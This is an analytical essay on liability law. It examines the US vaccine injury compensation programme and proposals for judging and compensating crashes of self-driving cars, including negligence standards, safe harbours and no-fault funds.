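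High vaccine prices can leave children unprotected. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with DTP and polio vaccines by about a million. This is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise, that people suffer injuries they would otherwise have been spared, although the estimate is of missed vaccinations rather than illnesses.

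Philipson and colleagues estimate that the lower DTP price in 1995 increased the total benefit to buyers and makers by 11%. They assume that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.25%, a figure that comes from drugs whose patents had expired. Demand for DTP vaccines may have responded less, because every state required children to have them before attending school.

Kim and colleagues compared four vaccines that the Act covered with others that it did not, from 1980 to 1995. They found that makers distributed more doses of the covered vaccines after the Act passed, but clinical trials, their measure of new development, generally did not increase. When Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for certain vaccines, output rose three to six times as much as it had after the Act, and development rose as well. Reducing makers' liability seems to have helped keep existing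 vaccines on sale, but a guaranteed buyer gave makers a stronger reason to develop new ones.

### When a regulator already sets the standard

Lower prices are only good news if vaccines stayed as safe as before. Philipson and colleagues use a simple model to work out when they would. Let *s* be the safety of a vaccine, *c(s)* the cost of making a dose, which rises with safety, and *d(s)* the expected legal cost per dose, which falls. Without a regulator, the company chooses the level of safety that minimizes

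*c(s) + d(s)*

If an agency also bans any vaccine below a minimum level of safety, the ban changes what the company does only if the company would otherwise have fallen short. In that case, the company meets the minimum and goes no further.

| Safety | Cost of making a dose | Expected harm per dose | Total if the company pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| Medium | $3 | $2 | $5 |
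| High | $5 | $1 | $6 |

If the price equals the company's costs and the company pays for the harm, it chooses medium safety, where its total cost is lowest. If it is instead exempt from paying and buyers can't tell the safety levels apart, it chooses low safety.

Suppose first that the agency requires high safety. The company will make the high-safety vaccine whether or not anyone can sue, so liability only raises the price from $5 to $6. Parents who have learned about the risk from the agency will also count the $1 of harm. Few of them expect to collect damages, so they behave as if the dose cost $7, when its cost to society is $6. A parent who values it at $6.50 turns it down, but would accept it if an exemption from liability lowered the price to $5.

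If the agency requires only low safety, an exemption from liability is more dangerous. The company drops from medium to low safety, the price falls from $5 to $2, and the expected harm doubles to $4. More people can afford the vaccine, but each faces a bigger risk, so society may gain or lose.

The argument for an exemption holds even if the agency chooses badly. In the example, high safety costs society more than medium safety, but once the agency requires high safety, lawsuits cannot restore the medium option.

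Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's minimum is probably binding, because drug companies seldom run more clinical trials than the agency demands and few lawsuits allege that a company broke FDA rules or misled the agency. This evidence is indirect and comes from a 1993 study of drugs and medical devices in general.

The model also leaves out the fact that a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other people. This strengthens the case for an exemption, because a parent who refuses an expensive dose harms more than her own child. One argument against an exemption is that an agency can set minimum safety standards only for dangers it knows about. A trial of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including even one case of an injury that strikes one person in 100,000. If such a danger appears after approval, the threat of lawsuits may make the company investigate. Philipson and colleagues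 concede that liability can make up for poor enforcement by the FDA, in which case an exemption might reduce safety as well as prices.

### Whether vaccines became less safe

Philipson and colleagues tested whether the programme affected vaccine safety, using reports from 1990 to 2006 in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a federal database of health problems that people report after vaccination. They compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the programme with eight that they class as introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philipson and colleagues concluded that the programme had not led to more dangerous vaccines.

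That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Anyone can send a report to VAERS, and the database includes reports without any attempt to determine whether the vaccine caused the problem. Makers sent 42% of the reports and patients only 7%. The researchers also had no count of doses for each vaccine, so they divided the reports by the number of children of the recommended age, vaccinated or not.

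Report rates can be misleading, even within Philipson and colleagues' own data. DTaP, which replaced DTP in the 1990s, has 8.43 reports per 100,000, compared with 4.35 for DTP, although they describe DTaP as the safer vaccine. A measure that makes the safer vaccine look nearly twice as dangerous is of little use for judging the effect of a change in the law. Even with better data, differences among 13 vaccines against different diseases could have many explanations other than liability.

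The arrival of DTaP is better evidence. It reached the market in 1994, when its makers already had the Act's protection, and it improved on the product that had caused the lawsuits. But the lawsuits of the early 1980s may have persuaded the makers to start developing it, and nobody knows whether it would have arrived sooner if parents could still have sued over the old design.

### The case against the programme

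Some critics think the Act went too far in protecting makers. In *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010) argue that federal vaccine programmes give makers "virtual immunity" and injured people modest compensation at best. They oppose a return to state lawsuits, which they consider expensive, inefficient and inconsistent. Instead they would sort injuries by whether the risk was known, how likely it was, and whether reasonable care could have removed it. *Bruesewitz* largely eliminated that last distinction for vaccine designs.

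Pakaluk (2025), in *Restoring the Balance Between Children's Interests and Public Health*, makes two further objections. The first is that makers lost their economic reason to keep vaccines safe. She also makes disputed claims about the dangers of vaccines, but her argument about incentives does not depend on them. She overstates this argument, since a company can still lose its FDA approval, its sales or a lawsuit over a contaminated batch. The Act weakened a narrower incentive, the one to replace an approved design with a better one.

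Her second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Act took the job of proving harm away from plaintiffs' lawyers, who had strong reasons to look for evidence. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff can demand a company's internal documents. But a vaccine claim is against the government, and the claimant does not need to show that the maker did anything wrong. The claimant's lawyer has little reason to search the maker's files, so a warning in them from one of its scientists could go undiscovered.

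Claimants also have practical complaints. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* reports that a claim takes two to three years on average, and that the $250,000 limits have not changed since 1986, although consumer prices have roughly tripled. Many claimants must still argue with government lawyers over what caused the injury. The law allows only eight special masters to decide claims, and the fund has a surplus, so the delay is not due to a lack of money.

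The latest figures that American Action Forum gives, from January 2026, show how the programme has worked in practice:

- People had filed more than 29,000 petitions since 1988.
- Special masters had decided 25,652 of them, and 12,588 claimants, or 49%, had received compensation.
- The fund had paid about $5.5 billion, or roughly $440,000 per successful claim.
- For vaccines distributed from 2006 to 2023, about one person received compensation for every million doses.

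The last two figures imply a cost of about 44 cents a dose. This is less than the lowest tax, 75 cents, which helps explain the surplus. About 60% of compensation comes through settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of successful claims does not measure how many injuries vaccines caused.

The programme has much lower legal costs than the lawsuits it replaced. Philipson and colleagues found that by 2009 it had paid patients about $2.3 billion and lawyers about $140 million, or 6 cents per dollar of compensation. Their figure omits the cost of running the programme and of any later court cases, but those costs would have to be enormous to bring the total near $7 per dollar of compensation.

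### Attempts to change or repeal the protection

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became US health secretary in 2025, has been changing the policies the programme depends on. He dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. In January 2026 the government stopped recommending that all children get several vaccines, including those against flu and rotavirus. In March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes.

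These recommendations affect liability because the programme generally covers a vaccine only if the government recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine that the FDA approved in 1998, had no such recommendation, so its maker, SmithKline Beecham, had no protection from lawsuits. In 1999 a law firm sued on behalf of 121 people who blamed the vaccine for arthritis and other problems. An FDA review in 2001 found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous, but the company withdrew it the next year. The company settled in 2003, paying $1 million in legal fees and nothing to the people who said the vaccine had injured them.

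Reason presents LYMErix as a warning about lawsuits, and the case fits the fourth premise well. But doctors had less reason to offer a vaccine that the government did not recommend, so weak demand may have made the company more willing to give up LYMErix.

Other proposals would make it easier to collect from the fund. One petition asks the government to add more than 300 conditions to the injury table, so that claimants with those conditions would no longer have to prove causation. At the programme's average payment, a $4 billion surplus would cover only about 9,000 claims. By 2010, people had already filed more than 5,000 claims linking autism to a vaccine preservative, although the FDA and the main American medical bodies had found no causal link. If the table included common conditions that vaccines do not cause, the fund could run out unless Congress raised the tax.

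In October 2026 Kennedy began another effort to document injuries, which includes a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected cases to VAERS. Paying doctors would probably increase the number of reports even if vaccines were no more dangerous, which would make comparisons like the one by Philipson and colleagues even harder.

The most direct challenge to the 1986 bargain is a bill that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky introduced in February 2026, with Senator Mike Lee of Utah as co-sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026) would let an injured person sue a vaccine's maker, or whoever administered it, without going through the programme first. It would repeal the section that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Bruesewitz*. The fund would remain as an alternative, but nobody could collect from both the fund and a lawsuit. The bill would also end the separate emergency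 protection for COVID-19 vaccines.

The sponsors mainly argue for equal treatment, since vaccine makers have legal protections that other medical companies do not (Rand Paul's office, *Dr. Rand Paul Introduces the End the Vaccine Carveout Act*, 2026). Supporters of an earlier House version argued that the protection had kept makers from any real accountability (Harriet Hageman's office, *Hageman Cosponsors Bill to Hold Manufacturers Accountable for Vaccine Injuries*, 2024). The bill would also address the complaint about hidden documents by letting plaintiffs demand them from makers again.

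Opponents of repealing the liability shield expect vaccine makers to leave the market. *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that public health experts say the repeal bill could severely reduce vaccine production and distribution. Five companies now dominate the US market, so losing even one could matter.

Keeping the fund would do little to reassure the makers, because claimants with the most to gain would go to court. The fund pays at most $250,000 for a child's death, while a 10% chance of a $5 million verdict is worth $500,000 before legal costs. A family could also keep its petition open while it sued, and drop it only if it won damages. Makers would pay the tax and also defend the largest claims. The Supreme Court thought a similar arrangement would fail to bring makers back to the market.

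Plaintiffs might not win many of these cases. Courts have generally treated drugs as products that nobody can make entirely safe. As a result, most drug lawsuits concern warnings instead of designs, according to Philipson and colleagues. Apolinsky and Van Detta agree that this makes such claims very hard to win. But makers might leave the market even if they expected to win, as DuPont's experience with jaw implants suggests.

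Reason prefers a different bill, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, which would add more special masters, increase the amounts claimants can receive, and move pending claims over COVID-19 vaccines into the programme. These changes would deal with the delays and outdated limits, and the existing surplus could pay for some of the larger awards. They would not give anyone a new reason to look through a vaccine maker's files.

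## Whether to judge the machine against a person or against a better machine

Since *Bruesewitz*, nobody can sue a vaccine maker for failing to design a safer vaccine. The maker of a self-driving car has no such protection, so courts have to decide how good its car must be. A maker whose cars crash less often than people do may seldom pay damages if courts compare its cars with human drivers. It may have to pay for most of its cars' crashes if courts compare them with a better car, however many other crashes its cars have prevented.

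### Four benchmarks and two crashes

A court could compare a self-driving car with a reasonable person in the same situation, with the average person over many trips, with the best machine on the market, or with the same car after its next software update. Two hypothetical crashes show how much the choice matters.

- **The lorry crash.** A car that crashes a tenth as often as people do approaches a parked lorry with a photograph of an open road on its back doors. The software mistakes the photograph for the road, and the car hits the lorry and injures its driver. Any attentive person would have stopped.
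- **The night crash.** Another car often stops for pedestrians whom no driver could have seen. One night it hits a man in dark clothes. A human driver would have hit him too, but a rival's car with a heat-sensing camera would have stopped.

| Benchmark | Does the maker pay for the lorry crash? | Does the maker pay for the night crash? |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable person in the same situation | Yes | No |
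| The average person over many trips | No | No |
| The best machine on the market | Yes, if that machine would have stopped | Yes |
| The same car after its next update | Yes, if the update corrects the fault | Yes, if the update corrects the fault |

The average person is the most lenient benchmark. Under it, the lorry driver gets no compensation, although any attentive person would have avoided hitting him. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could meet the benchmark while driving worse than a sober person.

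Comparing each car with the best machine puts the most pressure on makers to improve. But no car is likely to be best at everything. If the court may choose a different rival car for each crash, it can nearly always find one that would have avoided it, so even the safest maker would pay for almost every crash its cars have.

A machine's next update is a poor benchmark for judging it, because the company that corrects faults fastest would create the most evidence against itself. This is one reason federal courts generally exclude later repairs as proof of a defect.

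### Abbott's "reasonable computer"

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes using the reasonable person as the standard at first and the machine later. He argues that the law now favours people over machines. If a worker and a machine cost a business the same, the business will prefer the worker, because victims must prove that the worker was careless but need only prove that the machine was defective.

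In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) says Abbott and other scholars exaggerate how strict product liability is. Casey argues, as do Twerski and Henderson, that most states judge designs by something close to negligence. If they are right, Abbott's reform would reduce makers' liability less than Abbott expects. Makers may still pay more per accident than drivers do, but mostly for reasons other than the legal test.

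Abbott next argues that once machines are safer than people, replacing people prevents more deaths than improving the machines. He imagines a person and a computer that each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion.

| Change | Deaths caused by the person | Deaths caused by computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 110 |
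| The computer becomes ten times safer | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| A second computer replaces the person | – | 20 | 20 |

The arithmetic is right, but no liability rule would replace every driver at once. Making the computer ten times safer saves nine lives, the same number as moving a tenth of the person's miles to the original computer. If lighter liability moved fewer miles than that and prevented the tenfold improvement, more people would die. Making computers safer also matters more as they take over more of the driving. With Abbott's figures, once computers drive about 91% of all miles, making them ten times safer saves more lives than replacing the remaining drivers.

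To qualify for the negligence rule, a maker would have to prove that its machine is probably safer on average than a person. If a car were worse than people at avoiding white cars but safer overall, its maker would keep the negligence rule even after a crash with a white car. If a maker predicted one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs showed that the actual rate was one per 50 million, the maker would be strictly liable again.

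It is hard to prove that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A company could make its car appear much safer just by choosing where it drives. Koopman and Widen also describe a car whose automatic emergency braking makes it safer than the older cars around it, but whose self-driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car with a person at the wheel. That car would have a better safety record than the average driver even though its software causes additional deaths.

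Abbott would then have the court judge what the machine did instead of how the company designed it. In his example, if a crane operator drops a steel frame in the wrong place and injures someone, a court asks whether he was careless. If the crane tips over, the court looks for a defect. The court also looks for a defect when an unmanned crane drops the frame in the wrong place, although the crane made the same mistake as the operator.

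One problem with judging a machine against a person is that they have different abilities. In 2018 an Uber test car with a backup driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. After watching the car's video, the police chief said that Herzberg had come "from the shadows" and that no human could have reacted in time. But the car also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and both work in the dark. Investigators later blamed Uber's software. Casey treats the case as a warning against excusing a machine because a person would have failed.

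Abbott's most radical proposal is to judge people by the machine's standard once machines are safer and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a woman driving at 40 miles an hour, and she cannot stop in time. Today she might owe nothing. Under Abbott's rule she would be liable if an automated version of her car would have stopped in 100 feet. The rule would not apply if no such machine existed, if she could not get one or it was prohibitively expensive, or if something such as a regulation required a human driver.

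Judging drivers against machines would make some of them liable even when they did their best. Abbott replies that courts already do that to people with poor eyesight or slow reflexes, and that in 1837 an English court refused to lower the standard for a man of below-average intelligence. A good driver would become a below-average one once most of the traffic was automated. Abbott adds that an injured child is no better off because a person, rather than a computer, was driving.

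The rule would also help narrow the gap between what people and makers pay. In the earlier invented example, people paid for half of their accidents, and a machine had to be nine times safer to break even. If people paid for 90%, the machine would need to be only five times safer, which it was. But a higher legal standard would not enable a driver with $25,000 of insurance and no savings to pay more, and a driver who hits a tree would still have nobody to compensate.

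In the final stage, Abbott would judge machines against other machines, such as by comparing a self-driving Audi's stopping time with a Volvo's. He leaves open whether the court should use the industry's custom, its average or its safest car. Until that stage, the maker in the night crash owes no damages, so it would save none by adding a heat-sensing camera. (Negligence has the same weakness in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model.) Abbott accepts weaker pressure to improve in exchange for faster adoption, and suggests that regulators could set minimum safety standards if society wants more.

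### A duty of care for the "computer driver"

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) also want to apply negligence to self-driving cars, but mainly to help victims. They propose that legislatures create a legal category, the "computer driver", and hold the car's manufacturer liable for the computer driver's negligence. A victim could then win by showing that the car ran a red light, without paying an expert to criticise its design.

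Abbott expects negligence to lighten the maker's burden, and Widen and Koopman expect it to make claims cheaper to bring. Both could be right, because Abbott compares negligence with a stricter rule that makes the maker pay for every crash, while Widen and Koopman compare it with a design test that requires expert evidence and so is easier on the maker when the driving error is obvious. In the liability formula, replacing that design test with negligence would make the maker pay for obvious errors more often but reduce the legal fees for each claim.

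Widen and Koopman, unlike Abbott, don't require the maker to prove that its cars are safer than people, and they would not let it use a good record to excuse a negligent act. Victims could also bring a product claim. In the night crash, the negligence claim would fail, but the man could still argue that the car should have had a better camera.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) drafts definitions that would require the computer driver to take at least as much care as an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. If the car hands control to a human, she would have a set period in which no court could find her partly at fault. Otherwise the usual rules on shared fault would apply, so a speeding motorcyclist who hit an automated car could still lose some or all of his damages.

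Oscar Nilsson, the motorcyclist, had already tried something similar. His complaint against General Motors accused the Cruise car itself of driving negligently, but the two sides settled before any court decided whether a car can be negligent.

An "attentive" driver can mean different things. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired person who always watches the road. The newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adapts to the circumstances. The article applies both standards to a Waymo crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off. We can use a model that starts when the danger appears to judge whether the car braked quickly enough. By Koopman's standard, the car should perhaps have been going more slowly before anyone stepped out.

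Judging the car only by crashes that were its fault would also miss some dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The drivers behind might be legally at fault every time, but more people would still get hurt, so Koopman and Widen want safety statistics to include every crash, whoever was to blame.

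### What the car's records can prove

Casey thinks courts need neither a new category nor a new liability rule. He relies on an old principle called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not show what had gone wrong inside. The court let him infer carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses.

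Casey compares the warehouse to a car's software. A victim does not need to find the faulty line of code if the car's sensors recorded what happened. The court would first look for evidence that a person caused the crash. If it found none, it could infer that the car was at fault, and the maker would have to produce contrary evidence or risk losing.

California's crash reports suggest that this often works. From 2014 to September 2018, companies reported 86 crashes in which a car was driving itself, and Casey counts only two in which the car was at fault. He says investigators resolved all of them without reading the software. But the companies wrote those reports, and most did not lead to a contested lawsuit. The Cruise and Tesla cases show that a maker's control of the recordings can matter a lot.

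A perfect recording of the night crash would show where the man was and when the car braked, but the court would still have to decide whether the car should have seen him. Casey proposes judging a machine by its actual capabilities. That standard is demanding for a car with excellent sensors, but it could be too lenient to a maker that left such sensors out, unless the victim can also challenge the design.

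### A safety threshold before sale

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would rely on testing before sale instead of examining each crash. He thinks a maker should test its car until further testing would cost more than the safety it adds is worth. According to Casey, Geistfeld thinks a maker has met its duty on design once driving data from its fleet show the car to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. This would be a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets a set standard. Neither the lorry driver nor the man in dark clothes could then win by challenging the design.

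A maker would know before launch roughly what it might owe, which would answer Walker Smith's worry that unpredictable liability alone can delay a product. But Casey objects that nothing in the law makes "twice as safe" the right threshold, and that Geistfeld does not define how to measure it. Halving the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads would still leave about 20,000, and makers that had reached the threshold would have less reason to prevent them.

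Casey also asks what would have happened if early car makers had received the same protection for being safer than the horse. In Chicago in 1916, horse-drawn vehicles killed nearly seven times as many people per vehicle as cars did in 1997. If the threshold had been twice as safe as a horse, car makers would have been protected long ago, whether or not they improved brakes or installed seat belts. A threshold that rose as cars improved would avoid this problem, but makers could no longer be sure of staying above it.

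### Whether accidents prevented should reduce damages

A more direct way to reward a safe machine would be to subtract the harm it prevents from the damages its maker owes. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, discuss a driver who hits a pedestrian while rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital. Suppose the pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80. Society has lost only 20, but no legal rule lets the driver deduct the 80. Similarly, a drug company whose product unexpectedly harms some patients and helps others would probably have to compensate the injured in full.

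Charging the driver 100 for a trip that cost society 20 may discourage trips worth making. Porat and Posner describe two ways to charge him the right amount:

- He pays the pedestrian 20, and she bears the other 80 unless she can recover it from the passenger.
- He pays the pedestrian 100 and recovers 80 from the passenger.

Neither way of crediting the maker for the accidents its automated cars prevent works well. If the maker deducts that benefit from the damages it owes, the injured lorry driver loses compensation because the cars made strangers safer. And the maker can't recover the money from the people it saved, because nobody knows who they are.

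A deduction would also weaken the maker's reason to prevent the remaining accidents. In Porat and Posner's example, a driver can take a crowded route, where the expected harm to pedestrians is $50, or an equally fast route where it is zero. The passenger gains $80 either way. If the driver can subtract that gain from his damages, he owes nothing on either route and has no financial reason to take the safe one. He gets no legal credit for the passenger's gain when nobody is hurt, so crediting him only after an accident makes injuring people relatively more attractive.

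The same would happen with the machine in the earlier invented example, which has 80 accidents where people would have had 400. It prevents 320, so a full deduction would cancel its maker's liability, and the maker would save nothing by cutting accidents from 80 to 40. Any machine at least twice as safe as people prevents at least as many accidents as it causes. If all accidents do equal harm, full deduction gives makers complete protection at the same threshold that Geistfeld reaches by a different argument.

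It is also hard to know which benefits a maker deserves credit for. If an ambulance would have taken the passenger just as quickly, the driver did her no good. Likewise, once a rival sells an equally safe car, that car would have prevented many of the accidents that one maker claims to have prevented. The people who benefit may also differ from the people who are hurt. Koopman and Widen cite a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which the public might reject despite the net saving of 900 lives. They write that a person who saves 1,000 lives is still responsible for a homicide.

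That comparison is a little unfair to makers, because the same design choice can make a machine better at one thing and worse at another, whereas a person's years of safe driving do not cause her to run a red light. A car that brakes for every doubtful shape will hit fewer pedestrians, but more drivers will run into it from behind. American law on design defects already allows for such trade-offs. Under the *Restatement*, a plaintiff cannot rely on an alternative design that would have prevented his injury but created equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

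The maker still gets no deduction for being safer than human drivers, so the second premise is largely right about that. But a government could reward makers without taking anything from victims. Abbott suggests grants, tax breaks or vouchers for people who trade in conventional cars. In the invented example, the machine costs 4.8 cents a mile more in liability and prevents 48 cents of harm. A subsidy of 5 cents a mile would cover the extra liability. The maker would receive it whether or not its machines injured anyone, so it would still save money by preventing crashes.

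### The standards now in law

In most American states, a court compares the car with a safer version that the maker could reasonably have built. In the night crash, suppose a heat-sensing camera costs $500 per car and would prevent one $1 million injury for every 1,000 cars over their lifetimes. It prevents $1,000 of harm per car, so leaving it out is probably a defect. If it would prevent only one such injury for every 4,000 cars, the benefit is $250 per car and the maker has a good defence. The victim can use the rival's car to show that the camera is feasible, but this doesn't show that the camera is worth its cost.

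The European Union has a different test. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. The maker can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker can also escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, unless the defect came from software under the maker's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

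Under the directive, a court may not find a product defective solely because a better product or an update exists or appears later. The rival's camera alone would therefore not prove a defect in the night crash, though it might influence what people are entitled to expect. In the lorry crash, the court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury, unless the maker rebuts the presumption. Courts can also order a maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which reduces the maker's advantage from controlling the recordings. The directive does not specify whether judges should base the public's expectations on human drivers or on other automated cars.

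Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer overall. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the test for human drivers. Balcombe notes in a presentation on self-driving software that the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver".

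The 2024 standard helps to determine which vehicles may drive themselves on British roads. A separate rule governs compensation for injured people and makes the insurer pay first. The standard is stricter than one based on the average driver. A car that drove better than the average person but worse than a careful one could save lives by replacing drunk drivers, but it would not meet the standard. If the government kept such a car off the road, people might suffer avoidable injuries, as in the fifth premise, but liability would not be the cause.

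## No-fault compensation for automated vehicle accidents

A no-fault scheme, like the vaccine programme, pays injured people without proof of carelessness or a defect, so courts would not need a benchmark for automated cars. But "no-fault" describes only what the victim has to prove, and the effect on makers depends on who pays. A fund that everyone pays into relieves makers of liability, while enterprise responsibility, under which makers pay for the accidents their products are involved in, usually adds to it.

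In the earlier hypothetical example, a machine was five times safer than human drivers, yet its maker paid 10.8 cents a mile for accidents while the drivers paid 6 cents. If taxpayers paid for all the machine's accidents, its maker would pay nothing, and the machine would have a 6-cent advantage over human drivers. If the maker paid for every accident instead of nine in ten, it would pay 12 cents, and the machine would have a 6-cent disadvantage. Real proposals are less extreme and differ in who finances the scheme, how much victims receive and whether victims can still sue.

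### Abraham and Rabin's plan

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) sets out the most detailed plan for enterprise responsibility, modeled on workers' compensation. Over a century ago, workers' compensation made American employers responsible for injuries at work whether or not they had been careless, and workers lost the right to sue them.

Under Abraham and Rabin's proposal, Congress would pass a single national law that would take effect once 25% of registered vehicles could drive themselves without a person ready to take over. They considered letting manufacturers opt in sooner, but feared that a company facing many lawsuits over a bad design would join to save money instead of fixing the design. They exclude cars that may ask a driver to take over, because separating the machine's errors from the driver's would be too hard.

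That 25% is a long way off. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Until then, ordinary liability law would apply, so the plan does little for a maker deciding today whether to launch a car.

Once the scheme began, it would cover any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of an automated car. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could all claim. The scheme would not pay an owner whose own negligence caused her injury, for instance by not installing a software update, but the scheme would have to prove the negligence. A cyclist who rode into the back of a car that was stopping properly would not qualify either. The scheme would not cover property damage, since most owners already insure against it.

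An injured person could receive:

- unlimited medical expenses, apart from small co-payments such as $25 for a visit to a doctor;
- up to $1 million for lost earnings, rising with inflation;
- up to $500,000 for a permanent or long-term injury, according to a fixed schedule.

A victim's family could receive up to $1 million for a death, four times what the vaccine fund pays. The limit on lost earnings is a compromise. A young, highly paid person with a permanent disability could lose far more than $1 million, but a higher limit would make poorer buyers pay, through the price of their cars, for benefits that only high earners could collect. Abraham and Rabin would let buyers purchase extra cover, perhaps up to $10 million.

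In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue the maker or its suppliers for ordinary damages, even for a familiar defect such as failed brakes. They could still seek punitive damages where state law allows them, and sue an outsider who caused the crash, such as a hacker or someone who dropped a heavy object from a bridge.

Makers would finance the compensation through a federal fund. Each would pay according to its market share at first, and later according to how often and how severely its cars injured people. The car owner's insurer would pass claims to the fund for a commission, and an administrative judge in each state would settle disputes, using only written submissions where possible.

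Abraham and Rabin made manufacturers, not car owners, responsible for compensation because owners would have no control over the driving. If owners had to insure themselves, a manufacturer would have a reason to improve its cars only if buyers compared insurance quotes for different models and the manufacturer noticed the effect on sales. Direct responsibility also encourages research into accidents that nobody can yet prevent. Suppose two cars exchange data to avoid each other, but one car's transmitter fails and they collide. The manufacturer of the other car would still have to compensate its own passengers, so it would have a reason to find a way to cope with such failures.

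### What the plan would cost makers

The plan requires a manufacturer to pay for more accidents, but it could reduce the cost of each one. Abraham and Rabin cite 1986 RAND research finding that 52% of the money spent on lawsuits over car accidents reached the injured person. RAND later estimated that a true no-fault system would spend only about 7% of its money on anything other than compensation.

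In the invented example, the maker spends $150,000 on each accident it pays for, including legal costs. The victim receives 52% of that, or $78,000. A no-fault scheme could pay the victim the same amount at a total cost of about $84,000. Paying for all 80 accidents would cost the maker 6.7 cents a mile, compared with 10.8 cents under ordinary law and the 6 cents that human drivers paid. But if the scheme paid victims for the full $150,000 of harm, the maker's cost would be 12.9 cents a mile. Whether enterprise responsibility burdens a maker therefore depends mostly on how generous the benefits are.

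Abraham and Rabin doubt that the cost would deter makers much, because automated cars are likely to be very profitable and payments to the fund would be more predictable than lawsuit costs. But their plan would still allow punitive damages, the least predictable part of the Florida verdict against Tesla, which weakens the second reason.

For decades, many of an automated car's crashes would be with conventional cars. If a careless human driver injured the automated car's passengers, Abraham and Rabin would prefer the passengers to claim from the fund and lose the right to sue the driver. For people in the conventional car, they discuss three options:

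- **Ordinary lawsuits.** An injured driver would have to prove a defect in the automated car, which brings back the expensive disputes that the scheme is meant to avoid.
- **Access to the fund.** This would reward makers for learning to avoid careless drivers, but they might have to compensate a drunk driver who hit one of their cars. The scheme could exclude the most reckless drivers when the automated car had little to do with the crash.
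- **Their own no-fault insurance.** Owners of conventional cars would pay for their own protection. Makers would have less reason to avoid hitting them, and some owners would not buy the insurance.

Under any of these options, makers of automated cars would pay for some human mistakes. For instance, when a human driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, that driver would usually be liable under ordinary law, but the plan would make Waymo pay for its own passengers' injuries.

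The legal scholar Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the plan for Jotwell, points out that it could make automated cars more expensive even though their safety is a reason to encourage them. Abraham and Rabin suggest a temporary tax credit for buyers, to offset the cost of compensating people in conventional cars. Bublick also doubts that the plan would end arguments about causation. Snow, a badly designed road or a fault in a traffic network can contribute to a crash, and someone would still have to decide whether the injury "arose" from the car.

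### Pearl's victim compensation fund

Pearl, in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, proposes a scheme closer to the vaccine programme. Buyers and sellers of automated cars would share a sales tax, and the federal road safety regulator would use the money to pay people injured by those cars. A victim would have to file a claim and wait for an offer. She could then accept it and give up the right to sue the maker, or refuse it and go to court. Either way, she could still sue a careless human driver.

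Joining would be voluntary, but makers that joined would have to share safety data, and the regulator could require them to correct a design problem by a deadline. The programme needs these requirements because a flat tax does not reward makers for safety. A maker that halved its crashes would pay the same tax on each car, whereas its payments under Abraham and Rabin's plan would eventually fall by about half.

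The right to refuse an offer protects victims, but the largest claims could still go to court, as they could under the Senate's vaccine bill. Pearl expects the fund's speed and predictability to keep most people out of court. That would save makers the cost of defending many smaller cases, but the fund would do less to protect them from a verdict like Tesla's.

Pearl estimates that the fund would pay out about $2 billion a year, assuming that automated cars reduce crashes by 94%. If companies sold 7.4 million automated cars a year, a tax of $270 on each would cover this. But Pearl mistakenly counts only 3% of current deaths and injuries instead of the 6% that would remain. Correcting the error doubles the cost to about $4 billion and the tax to about $530.

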